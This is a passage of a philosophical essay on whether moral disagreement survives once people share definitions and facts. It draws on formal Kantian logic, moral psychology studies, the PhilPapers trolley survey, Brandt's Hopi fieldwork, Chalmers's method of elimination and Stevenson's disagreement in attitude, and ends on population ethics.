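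FULL, the logic in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, also uses the practical reading but defines maxims differently. Singh's maxims include the act, its purpose and its circumstances. FULL leaves out the circumstances because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. A pharmacist might otherwise propose to break his promises only on Tuesdays when he has exactly five doses left, and a world in which everyone did that would hardly differ from ours.

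In FULL, a maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the background facts together with the agent's willing both the maxim and its universal version. In the main example, Karli needs money to travel and thinks of getting it by falsely promising to repay Jan. The proof uses three background facts:

- Somebody else also wants money to travel.
- A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
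- People believe such promises only if nobody in their world makes false ones.

If everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, then by the first fact somebody makes one. By the third, nobody then believes promises to repay, so by the second, Karli's promise won't get her the money. But in acting on her maxim, she assumes that it will. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible. The paper gives the proof step by step but does not report a machine check of it.

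Each step follows, but the third fact is far too strong. Suppose someone in Karli's world has already made a false promise to repay. Then nobody there believes any such promise, and no promise brings in money. An *honest* promise to repay Jan would also fail the test, because Karli would be relying on a means she is committed to thinking useless. The paper acknowledges that promising survives the occasional broken promise, and proposes adding quantifiers such as "most" in later work.

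The answer can also depend on how someone words the maxim. FULL forbids Karli from murdering Jan to get a job. But the paper concedes that the result might be different if one described the murder as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but leaves out what matters. Similarly, two maxims might describe what the pharmacist did. "I will break my promise to Ana in order to save five people" seems to pass, because the drug would still save the five in a world where nobody trusted pharmacists. "I will make Ana a promise I may not keep, in order to reassure her" seems to fail, because in that world the promise wouldn't reassure her.

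A correct derivation can even end in a sentence that nobody would want to assert. FULL forbids Karli to refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, because she could not stay alive in a world without help. It defines an act as obligatory for a purpose when omitting the act for that purpose is impermissible. So Karli is obliged to help somebody *in order to have leisure*. The paper reads this as a duty to help somebody, which is surely what Kant meant but not what the formula means under the paper's own definitions.

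There is also a computational limit, because no general procedure can confirm every permission. Proving that a maxim is forbidden requires finding a contradiction, while proving that it is permitted requires showing that none exists. FULL includes ordinary first-order logic, and Stenseke's survey gives a theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in that logic, whether it is consistent. A search that has found no contradiction after a week might still find one the next day. For simple maxims, though, a person can often see that no contradiction will turn up.

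### Conflicts that come from the encoding

Writing a situation in logic takes skill, so researchers have begun to use language models for this. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, an October 2026 study, used a solver called Z3 to check dilemmas from novels. The study instructed the language model to make the two duties mutually exclusive when possible, and suggested asserting a statement for one duty and the negation of that statement for the other.

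This can create a conflict that isn't in the story. Suppose the pharmacist has ten doses, enough for all six patients. A model following the suggestion might encode the duty to Ana as "Ana gets the drug" and the duty to the others as "Ana does not get the drug". Z3 will correctly find that each duty can be met alone but not both together, just as it would with five doses. A better encoding would include the stock. Let a be 1 if he treats Ana and 0 if he doesn't, and let n be the number of others he treats. With ten doses, 5a + n can't exceed 10, so he can treat everyone (a = 1, n = 5) and there is no conflict. With five doses, 5a + n can't exceed 5, so the conflict is real because treating Ana leaves nothing for the others.

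The study's check catches some bad encodings. In one batch of 130 invented dilemmas, it rejected 20 because the duties were compatible and 9 because the encoding was defective, usually because the description of the situation already ruled out one of the duties. The sample answer in the instructions, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, has the same defect. The description of the situation states that he has stolen the bread and the second duty states that he has not, so that duty could never be fulfilled and the example would fail the study's check. The study warns that Z3 checks the encoding, not the narrative.

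A program that resolves conflicts depends just as heavily on its encoding. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes one that compares acts by which principles they violate, starting with the most important. Its illustrative list puts protecting life at 100, truthfulness at 50 and keeping commitments at 30, and the numbers only indicate an order. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, the program ranks a lie above the truth without a written exception to the rule about lying, because telling the truth endangers a life.

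The program's answer for the pharmacist is more surprising: he should treat Ana and let the five die. The program records whether an act violates a principle, not how many people suffer as a result. Somebody dies whichever he chooses, so if he enters both acts as endangering life, they tie on that principle. They differ only on commitments, near the bottom of the list, where his promise to Ana decides the answer. The result would be the same if treating her left five hundred people to die. If Ana released him from his promise, the program would find no difference between the two acts and report that it needed more information, although he had already entered everything it had a place for. He could replace the yes-or-no entry with a count of deaths, and the answer would then be to treat the five. Drechsler and Plump accept that formal methods can expose disagreements of this kind but can't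 settle them, and that any proof is relative to the chosen principles and the description of the world.

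## Do people who share the words and the facts still disagree?

So far we have only assumed that the pharmacists disagree. To find out whether real people who share the definitions and the facts would still disagree, we have to ask them. Psychologists have put life-and-death dilemmas to thousands of people, but they usually classify the answers using a definition of "utilitarian" that differs from the philosophers'.

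### What psychologists count as a utilitarian answer

In the *footbridge* case, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues used dilemmas like this in a brain-imaging study in 2001. Researchers who followed them call it a "utilitarian" judgement to approve of the push and a "deontological" one to reject it. (Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good.)

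A utilitarian who expected all six people to have similar lives ahead of them would approve. But someone could also approve while believing two things that no utilitarian believes, that criminals deserve to suffer even when it does no good and that he owes nothing to strangers abroad. In Ana's case, the label "utilitarian" could go to the wrong person, because a utilitarian who measures welfare in years would treat Ana, although treating the five saves more lives.

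The answers are also ambiguous because a person who approves of the push may care a great deal about the five workmen, or may just not mind pushing someone off a bridge. In 2013 the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski separated these possibilities with *process dissociation*, a method from memory research. As *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* explains, the method compares situations where two tendencies favour the same response with ones where they favour different responses.

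Each dilemma therefore has two versions. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives an example in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby is about to cry and give them away. In the *incongruent* version, the soldiers will murder everyone they find, so concern for outcomes favours smothering the baby, while reluctance to do harm favours leaving it alone. In the *congruent* version, the soldiers will only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so both tendencies favour leaving the baby alone.

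Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer, and D the probability that reluctance to do harm decides it when concern for outcomes doesn't. The person rejects the harm in a congruent dilemma if either tendency decides the answer, and in an incongruent one only if reluctance does:

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Solving these for U and D gives

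U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)

D = P(reject, incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose Paul and Rita each answer ten dilemmas in both versions. Each rejects the harm in three of the incongruent ones, so they score as equally utilitarian under the older method. But Paul rejects the harm in eight of the congruent dilemmas and Rita in only three. Paul's U is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and his D is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Rita's U is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and her D is 0.3. She is as willing to kill the baby to spare the town some hard labour as to save everyone's life, so nothing in her answers suggests that she is weighing outcomes.

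Most people are less sensitive to outcomes than Paul. In *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, the average U was 0.19 and the average D was 0.47. One score can also change without the other. In an experiment in *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, some participants read that the person to be sacrificed was guilty and others read that he was innocent. D was about 0.8 standard deviations lower when he was guilty, but U did not detectably differ.

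Neither score shows that anyone holds a moral theory. *Social class and moral judgment* suggests calling the scores "outcome-maximization" and "harm rejection" tendencies, because people's decisions may be consistent with a principle without reflecting it. Paul may never have considered whether the right act is the one that maximises welfare.

### Harming one person and helping everyone

In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues tested whether people who approve of such sacrifices also care more about everyone's good. They ran four online studies in the United States and measured correlations, which range from −1 to 1, where 0 means that one measure doesn't help predict the other.

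Among 194 people, approval of sacrifices correlated at 0.29 with psychopathic traits, measured by questions such as whether they care about life's losers, and at 0.25 with leniency about business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year. In the next study, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in developing countries. Those who approved of more sacrifices said they would give slightly less (a correlation of −0.12), though this link was no longer detectable once the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits. The same people approved of about half of the sacrifices that would also save themselves but only about 40 per cent of those that would save only others, a distinction an impartial utilitarian would not make.

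The remaining studies tested whether judgements about sacrifices were connected with views typical of utilitarians. Among 190 people, these judgements had almost no correlation (−0.03) with views about foreign aid and future generations. Among another 232 people, they had almost no correlation (−0.04) with judgements about seven new dilemmas, in which someone could do more good by giving up a comfort or by not favouring their family or country.

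The link with psychopathic traits is weak. A correlation of 0.29 means that these traits account for about 8 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and in the study of 190 people the link disappeared. The studies more consistently found no connection with impartial concern, though one of the tests is weak evidence for this. The 232 participants could give away up to a dollar of real money, and their donations were unrelated to their judgements about sacrifices, but the donations were also unrelated to their answers to the new dilemmas about helping.

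Kahane, Everett and colleagues then built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two things separately, in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017). They collected 94 statements and had 11 moral philosophers, including Peter Singer and John Broome, review them. They tested 77 statements on 960 people and kept nine. Five measure *impartial beneficence*, for example that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could help others a great deal. The other four measure willingness to do *instrumental harm*, for example that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

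Scores on the two parts, beneficence and harm, correlated at only 0.04 among the 960 people and 0.14 in a new sample of 282. Of those 282, 50 scored high on both parts, 67 only on beneficence, 47 only on harm and 118 on neither. They also read a full statement of classical utilitarianism, and their agreement with it correlated at 0.37 with beneficence and 0.16 with harm. This suggests that beneficence is closer to what people find attractive in the theory.

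The researchers also gave the scale to 81 people who worked on moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students, and found a correlation of 0.75 between the two parts. This makes sense if philosophers try to make their views consistent, since someone who accepts that only total welfare matters has to accept both making sacrifices and imposing them on others. But studying philosophy may not cause the correlation, which was just as high among the graduate students as among their seniors. People who already combine the two attitudes may be more likely to take up philosophy, or philosophers may learn to combine them early on.

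*Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018) defends the older dilemmas against their critics. It calls a judgement "utilitarian" because it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. On that definition, it's no objection that some people who approve of the push are selfish. Conway and colleagues also used process dissociation and found that antisocial traits went with a low D, not a high U. Like Rita, callous people approve of more sacrifices because they are less reluctant to do harm. If so, the earlier correlations arose from treating approval as a single tendency.

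Their other evidence was that philosophers who called themselves consequentialists endorsed sacrifices more often than those who favoured deontology or virtue ethics. But the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* calls it a non sequitur to infer that ordinary people who endorse sacrifices share the philosophers' reasons. The Oxford results support this objection, because the two attitudes go together much more closely in philosophers than in ordinary people. But the same results also give the defenders some support. Among the 282 people, those with higher beneficence scores judged sacrifices somewhat less wrong (−0.21), a connection that the 2015 studies had not found.

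So the two groups can agree about most of the data while using "utilitarian" differently. It would be clearer to report approval of harm and impartial concern under separate names, though we couldn't learn from either what people think about Ana. The Oxford researchers dropped their statements about promises, partly because few people, whatever their moral views, think you may never break a promise. They also treated "right", "required", "should" and "obliged" as near-synonyms, since earlier studies had found that such changes in wording make little difference to people's answers. This is reasonable for a short questionnaire, but it doesn't test whether any two people mean the same thing by "right".

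### Philosophers on the switch and the footbridge

Philosophers are a better group for testing whether people who share the words and the facts still disagree. They know the same theories and are used to accepting the facts of an imaginary case. In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed them on two trolley cases. In the switch case, one can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Of 1,736 philosophers, 63 per cent thought or leaned towards thinking that one ought to turn it, and 13 per cent that one ought not to. In the footbridge case, 22 per cent of 1,740 philosophers favoured pushing and 56 per cent opposed it. Most of the others were undecided, thought there was no fact of the matter or found the question too unclear.

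Among the 1,401 who took a side on both cases, the answers combined as follows.

| | Push the man | Don't push him |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley | 370 | 690 |
| Don't turn it | 7 | 334 |

Nearly half of the philosophers would turn the trolley but not push the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. Hardly any would push but not turn. If they had been answering carelessly, more of them would have given that second pair of answers. The pattern looks more like a real disagreement over how much it matters that pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley, or attacks him directly.

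The survey can't rule out other explanations, such as that some philosophers did not accept the facts as given. Nine of the written-in answers to the footbridge case include the word "jump", presumably because their writers thought one should sacrifice oneself, an option the question did not offer. Others may have chosen "don't push" because they doubted that a man's body would stop a trolley.

There is also some evidence that the philosophers differed over words. The question was what one *ought* to do, and nine of the written-in answers to the switch case include "permissible". A philosopher who thinks that one may turn the trolley but doesn't have to can't express this by choosing "switch" or "don't switch". Two who chose "switch" might disagree about whether it is a duty, and one who chose "switch" might agree with one who wrote "permissible". Only about 5 per cent said that either question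 was too unclear to answer, but people can use a word in different ways without finding it unclear.

Some of the disagreement may come from the order in which philosophers saw the cases. Among those who took a side, answers to the switch question differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether the footbridge question came before or after it. Two philosophers with the same principles might therefore have given different answers.

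Language models can also give conflicting verdicts under a single theory. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested three small open models (7 to 20 billion parameters). For each scenario and each school of ethics, including utilitarianism, the researchers asked each model three questions that framed the same situation differently. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into logic, and the researchers compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the school and the scenario. Much larger models might do better, and some contradictions may come from the translation. The test can show that a model applies "utilitarian" inconsistently, but not which meaning of the word it was applying.

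### The Hopi and the culture of honour

Most philosophers who took the survey belong to one intellectual tradition, so they may disagree less than people in general. The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for deeper disagreement among the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona, and described his fieldwork in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). He learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. The adults he spoke to did not object, but most of his American readers would have called it cruel.

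Brandt asked the Hopi about their beliefs about birds and found none that would explain the difference. If they had thought that birds feel no pain, or that a bird that dies this way is rewarded in an afterlife, they could have shared his readers' principles and still reached a different verdict. But the Hopi thought that animals feel pain, and if anything regarded them as closer to human beings than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that the two groups probably had a basic difference of attitude.

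Critics doubt that fieldwork can establish this. In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker argued that people who seem to judge the same act differently are often judging different acts, because an act's meaning can vary between societies. Giving money to a stranger might be charity in one place and an insult in another. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams made a similar objection to Brandt in 1997. An outsider can ask about pain and the afterlife, but can't be sure he has asked about every belief that matters. The adults may also have tolerated the game without approving of it, as parents everywhere tolerate some of what children do.

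This objection makes Brandt's conclusion uncertain but doesn't refute it. Nobody can list every belief that might affect a moral judgement, so a critic can always suppose that an unlisted one explains the disagreement. At some point it becomes more reasonable to accept that the groups care about animals to different degrees, though one informant's remark about dead birds is rather weak evidence for this.

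In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used better-controlled evidence to argue against *moral realists* who hold that moral questions have objective answers and that informed, rational people would therefore tend to agree on them. They drew on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen into the "culture of honour" among white men in the American South, where many people think a man should answer a serious insult with violence. In one experiment, Cohen and Nisbett sent employers across the United States letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to a crime. In some letters he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and then dared him to fight. In others he had stolen cars because he needed money. Employers in the South and West replied more warmly and helpfully to the killer than employers in the North did, but not to the thief.

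The letters gave every employer the same account of the crime, a control Brandt lacked with the birds. The comparison with the thief also makes it unlikely that Southerners were simply kinder to people with a criminal record. Doris and Plakias thought that ignorance, self-interest and faulty reasoning were each unlikely to explain all of the difference between the regions, and that some moral disagreement would therefore remain even under ideal conditions.

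A realist can still look for a hidden difference of fact. Nisbett and Cohen traced the culture of honour to herding communities, where a man who let an insult pass might soon lose his animals to thieves. The experiment did not test whether Southern employers still believed that unanswered insults invite worse attacks. If they did, they might have agreed with Northerners about when violence is justified and disagreed only about what would happen without it. That belief would make more sense for a herder far from any sheriff than for a store manager, but people may keep a belief long after the circumstances that supported it have gone.

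It also did not ask whether the killing was wrong. A warm reply could come from an employer who thought the applicant had been right to fight, or from one who thought he had done something terrible under provocation and had been punished enough. A Northerner might agree with the second employer that the killing was wrong and still not want to hire the man. The letters are good evidence that people in different regions respond differently to the same crime, but weaker evidence that they disagree about whether it was wrong.

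Brandt did more than most later researchers to find out what his subjects meant, because he studied the Hopi's moral vocabulary as well as their verdicts. But even a thorough study like this can leave doubt about meaning. Suppose the Hopi had applied their word for "wrong" to everything that English speakers call wrong, except rough play with birds. They might have disagreed with English speakers about birds, or their word might have had a slightly different meaning, and listing more of the acts they called wrong would not by itself settle which.

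## What is left to dispute once the words are fixed?

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute like the one over the Hopi and their birds is only about a word. Without first defining the word, the parties stop using it and see whether they can still find something to disagree about.

### The man and the squirrel

Chalmers starts with a story that William James told in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing behind it and at its side. James thought that once people had made this distinction, they had nothing left to argue about.

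Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what a word means and their dispute arises wholly from that. He doesn't require that they mean different things by the word and that each be right in his own sense, because he thinks this would leave out some cases. Suppose both people intend "go round" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and English speakers mean only one thing. Then the two contradict each other, and one of them is wrong, but only about English. The same sentence can produce a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another. If someone denies that the man went round a squirrel because he thinks the animal was a mouse, the dispute is about the animal, not the meaning of "go round".

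### Banning the word

Chalmers calls his procedure the *method of elimination*:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. Roughly, this means that if they came to agree about the new sentence, they would also agree about the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If that sentence contains another suspicious word, ban it too and repeat.
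4. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was verbal, with one exception.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a man is a murderer. If we ban the word "murderer" and they still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, their dispute is real. Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have no such disagreement left once we ban "planet". They might still disagree about whether scientists should respect traditional usage, and settling that might end their argument. But Chalmers doesn't count this disagreement, because settling it would end the argument only by settling how to use "planet".

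For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends using subscripts. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom-1), and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom-2). If the first thinks freedom-1 is enough for moral responsibility and the second thinks responsibility requires freedom-2, they really disagree about responsibility. If they agree about how much responsibility each allows, they were only arguing about the word. Chalmers says that the question of which one is *really* freedom matters to someone studying how people use the word, but that answering it adds nothing important to our understanding of freedom-1 and freedom-2.

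The exception is a language with too few words. If "tall" were a language's only predicate, speakers who banned it might still disagree about who was tall, but they couldn't state the disagreement.

### Right-1 and right-2

Suppose two pharmacists, Leo and Mira, run the shop together and have jointly promised Ana the five doses. The five other patients would again gain 9 years each, so treating them would yield more years in total but break the promise to Ana. Leo says it is right to treat the five, and Mira says it is right to treat Ana.

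Leo and Mira can apply Chalmers's method once they replace "right" with two terms. An act is right-1 if no available act yields more years of life in total, and right-2 if it breaks none of their promises.

| Words they have banned | What they agree on | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" | Treating the five is right-1. Treating Ana is right-2. | "We ought to do what is right-1." |
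| "Right" and "ought" | Treating the five is what they ought-1 to do. Treating Ana is what they ought-2 to do. | "We have more reason to treat the five." |
| All moral words, and words like "reason" that do the same work | Every relevant sentence they can still form | Nothing they can state |

Ought-1 and ought-2 apply to the same acts as right-1 and right-2, so adding them doesn't help. Leo and Mira now agree about every relevant sentence they have left, but they still have to decide who gets the drug.

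Chalmers considers a similar dispute between a Kantian and a consequentialist. He thinks it is a *bedrock dispute*, a real dispute that nobody can restate in more basic words than "ought". His other candidates for bedrock words include "conscious". Two people might agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, but still disagree about whether it is conscious. He thinks such words are rare. If two people agree about everything they can say about an object without the word "car", but still disagree about whether it is a car, they surely disagree only about the word.

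But with "ought", as with "planet", the parties ban the word and can't find anything else to disagree about. Chalmers acknowledges the parallel, and he appeals mainly to intuition when he classifies the moral dispute as real. Someone without that intuition could say that Leo and Mira's silence shows there was nothing to dispute.

### The case for dissolving the dispute

Luke Muehlhauser came close to this position in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), an essay on the web forum LessWrong that opens with Singer's complaint about disputes over the definition of morality. Muehlhauser uses the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air but not if it means an experience in a brain, and nobody has to decide which definition is correct.

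Muehlhauser recommends treating moral words the same way. Suppose someone asks whether a northern European welfare state is better than a religious dictatorship, and explains that by "better" he means "tending to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures". The question is then about evidence, which Muehlhauser thinks favours the welfare state. Some definitions fail because they don't refer to anything. If "ought" means "approved of by a just and loving God", Muehlhauser answers that there is no such God. If someone asks Moore's question, "but is it good?", the speaker can reply that he has already explained how he is using "good" in this conversation.

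Muehlhauser could therefore tell Leo that treating the five is right in Leo's sense of the word, and tell Mira that treating Ana is right in hers. Both answers would be true, but they wouldn't help Leo and Mira decide what to do with the doses.

Muehlhauser called this *austere metaethics* and thought there was more to ethics. He contrasted it with *empathic metaethics*, which would help people who don't know what they mean by "right" by studying the mental processes behind their question. He suspected that no definition a person stipulates for "ought" matches what that person really means by it. If so, Leo and Mira probably don't mean right-1 or right-2 by "right", and they can agree about which acts are right-1 and which are right-2 while still disagreeing about what is right.

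Stephen Finlay offers a more systematic way to make the two compatible. He argues that every "ought" is relative to some end, even when the speaker doesn't mention it. Leo would then mean that they ought to treat the five in order for people to live as many years as possible, and Mira that they ought to treat Ana in order to keep their word. Each could accept the other's statement. McKeown-Green, Pettigrove and Webster (2012), in *Conjuring Ethics from Words*, object that anyone who rewrites moral sentences this way has to judge whether the new version leaves something out, and that this judgement depends on what they already think about obligation. Mira may well think that they ought to keep their word whatever their ends are, and would then say that the rewritten sentence leaves this out.

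### Can a definition hide a disagreement?

Will Sawin replied to Muehlhauser in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*. Sawin pointed out that when someone reasons from what he sees to what he will do, he can put every step into words, and the last is "I ought to do X". It would be strange to lose interest at that step. Sawin also denied that we must be able to translate every kind of claim into some other kind. Someone who says he understands claims about the past but not the word "will" might ask us to explain, without using that word, what we mean when we say that a chair will still be there tomorrow. We might fail, but we wouldn't conclude that we had nothing to say about tomorrow.

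In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai described two board members of an institute that plans to build an AI. One wants the AI to follow duties and the other wants it to maximise expected utility. If each uses "we should" only to report what follows from his own theory, they don't disagree, which seems absurd when they are arguing about what to build. Wei Dai compared them to one person who thinks that burning releases phlogiston and another who thinks that it is oxidation. If the first announces that by "fire" he means the release of phlogiston, they still disagree, but the disagreement is harder to see.

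Muehlhauser granted that the board members might really disagree in the sense of "should" that they intend but can't define, even if the definitions they stipulate are compatible. He also reported that when he asked people to replace their moral words, those who didn't believe in God usually realised that they didn't know what they meant by "morally good".

The comparison with fire shows that a stipulation can conceal a real disagreement, but it doesn't show that Leo and Mira have one, because the method of elimination works on "fire". The two theorists can ban the word and still disagree about whether a burning metal gives something off or takes something in. They can weigh the metal to find out, but Leo and Mira have no comparable test.

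### Bedrock or empty?

Muehlhauser suggested testing whether a dispute is real by checking whether the parties expect different things to happen. Leo and Mira don't, since they agree about who will live, and for how long, whichever choice they make. But every purely moral dispute would be empty by this test, so it can hardly settle whether any of them is real.

Wei Dai's alternative was to call a disagreement real if it implies a difference in what to do in at least one possible situation. Leo and Mira's disagreement passes this test, but so do some verbal disputes. Chalmers imagines a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel, so whether to claim it depends on what "go round" means. We can exclude this case by requiring that the difference remain after the parties agree on how people use the word. A survey of English speakers could settle who gets the prize. If it also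 showed that nearly everyone uses "right" to mean right-1, Mira could stop calling her choice "right" and still refuse to break the promise.

Chalmers makes a similar point about free will in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*. Suppose someone thinks that nobody is free if earlier causes determine everything, and a linguist convinces him that "free will" just means the ability to do what one wants. He can accept this and keep his view of responsibility by adding that free will in that sense doesn't make anyone morally responsible. Singer's Bill similarly kept his plans for the Mercedes after accepting a definition of "moral".

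The amended test separates Leo and Mira from the people arguing about the squirrel, which rebuts the claim that Leo and Mira have nothing left to disagree about. It doesn't show that one of them is mistaken, because two friends who want to have dinner together, but at different restaurants, would also pass it.

Chalmers mentions other signs that a word is bedrock. We may keep using it to explain other words but struggle to explain it, and questions like Moore's may stay open whatever definition we propose. "Ought" fits these signs fairly well. People can explain some disputes about whether a belief is justified, for instance, as disputes about what one ought to believe, but they have trouble explaining "ought" without a word much like it. Chalmers warns that none of these signs is conclusive, because we may not have found the underlying dispute yet. He also has no conclusive argument against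 the view that moral words are interconnected and none is more basic than the rest. This matters little to Leo and Mira, who have banned all of those words.

### Disagreement in attitude

The example of friends choosing a restaurant comes from the philosopher Charles Stevenson's essay collection *Facts and Values* (1963). People disagree *in belief* when their beliefs can't both be true. They disagree *in attitude* when one is for something, the other is against it or less in favour, and their attitudes can't both be satisfied. Disagreeing in attitude is different from disagreeing *about* attitudes. Two people who disagree about whether most voters favour a tax have different beliefs about the voters, but they may feel the same way about the tax.

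Stevenson thought that moral arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, but that disagreement in attitude predominates. Suppose a union says a company ought to pay its workers more, and the company denies it. They may disagree about the cost of living and what the company can afford. But if the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this fact irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the raise. If the company comes to favour the raise, the argument is over, even if they still disagree about the cost of living. If they come to agree about every fact either has mentioned and the company still opposes the raise, neither side will think the matter settled. Science can end such arguments only if shared beliefs lead people to share attitudes, and Stevenson saw no guarantee that they would.

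Stevenson's view explains Leo and Mira's silence differently. The method of elimination looks for a sentence that one of them accepts and the other rejects. But if Stevenson is right, they are divided because Leo favors treating the five and Mira favors treating Ana, and both accept that this is what each of them favors. They can still express their disagreement without moral terms, with Leo saying "Let's treat the five" and Mira saying "No, let's treat Ana".

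If "good" means "desired by me", disagreement about what is good vanishes, as Stevenson showed in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). "This is good" and "No, it isn't" become "I desire this" and "Well, I don't", which can both be true. He thought that people use moral words mainly to change attitudes, not to describe them, and compared this to irrigating a desert rather than describing one. This also suggests why Leo and Mira seem to agree once they replace "right" with right-1 and right-2. The new words give the same information about years and promises, but nobody uses them to urge anyone to do anything.

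Stevenson and Chalmers can agree that the dispute isn't verbal. Chalmers expects philosophers who think that moral sentences express attitudes to count some moral concepts as bedrock, even if those concepts don't refer to any property. But many people who think "ought" is bedrock also think that claims about what someone ought to do are true or false. On their view, Leo or Mira has a false belief, although nobody can state that belief without a moral word. On Stevenson's view, neither has to be wrong about anything, and they disagree only because they can't both get what they want.

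One reason to doubt Stevenson is that people sometimes wonder whether their own attitudes are mistaken. Mira may know that she favours treating Ana and still ask herself whether she ought to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson regarded such uncertainty as a disagreement with oneself. This fits Mira well if she also feels drawn to treating the five, but less well if she feels no such pull and only reflects that many people have been sure of their moral views and turned out to be wrong.

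Stevenson often wrote as if people disagree only when at least one of them wants to change the other's mind, but two people can surely disagree without knowing of each other. The encyclopedia suggests that he was describing what it takes to *have* an argument, and that opposed attitudes are enough for people to be in disagreement. But suppose Leo and Mira have separate shops in distant towns, and each faces a case like Ana's. Leo wants to treat the five in his town, Mira wants to keep her promise in hers, and both can do so. Their attitudes conflict only if each also cares what happens in the other's shop, or in any shop like it. Moral attitudes usually extend that far. If Leo didn't care what other pharmacists did, his choice would look more like a preference for one restaurant over another.

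With a phrase like "go round", it is reasonable to interpret people so that most of what they say comes out true. If a whole community consistently applies the phrase to different cases than we do, they probably mean something else by it. Chalmers argues that this reasoning fails for bedrock words. One community might say that only humans are conscious and another that flies are too, and both might have the same concept of consciousness. If "wrong" is bedrock, the Hopi could mean exactly what English speakers mean by it and disagree with them about birds, or about much more. So besides listing the acts they call wrong, an anthropologist would have to watch how they use the word, such as whether they scold children with it and whether those who call an act wrong try to stop it.

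## What makes one definition of a moral word better than another?

Leo and Mira each have an exact definition of "right", and neither has made a mistake in logic or arithmetic. To argue that one definition is better, they need a standard. An obvious one is how well a definition fits the moral judgements people hold most firmly. If a definition implied that a pharmacist may poison a patient he dislikes, almost everyone would reject the definition rather than change their view of poisoning. On this standard, a good definition would match all our firm judgements and extend them to cases like Ana's, where we are less sure.

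Sometimes no definition can fit all the firm judgements, because they contradict one another. The best-known proofs of this concern the word "better" when it compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

### Three definitions of "better"

Suppose one policy would lead to a population of 100 people at welfare level 10, and another to 300 people at level 4. Level 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. We could say that the better population has the higher total welfare, or the higher average. Or we could choose a *critical level*, subtract it from each person's welfare and then add up the results. With n people and a critical level of c, the value of a population is then

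(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

| What makes a population better | 100 people at level 10 | 300 people at level 4 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher total | 1,000 | 1,200 | The 300 |
| Higher average | 10 | 4 | The 100 |
| Higher total above a critical level of 2 | 100 × 8 = 800 | 300 × 2 = 600 | The 100 |

The three definitions always agree when both outcomes have the same number of people, so the pharmacist can ignore the differences between them. Those differences matter to a government planning for the next few centuries, because its policies affect how many people will exist.

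Each definition conflicts with a judgement that most people hold firmly. The total definition leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. If an excellent life is at level 100 and a life barely worth living is at 0.1, more than ten trillion lives at 0.1 have a higher total than ten billion at 100. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, adapts Parfit's picture of lives barely worth living, in which people work on an assembly line, eat potatoes and listen to Muzak.

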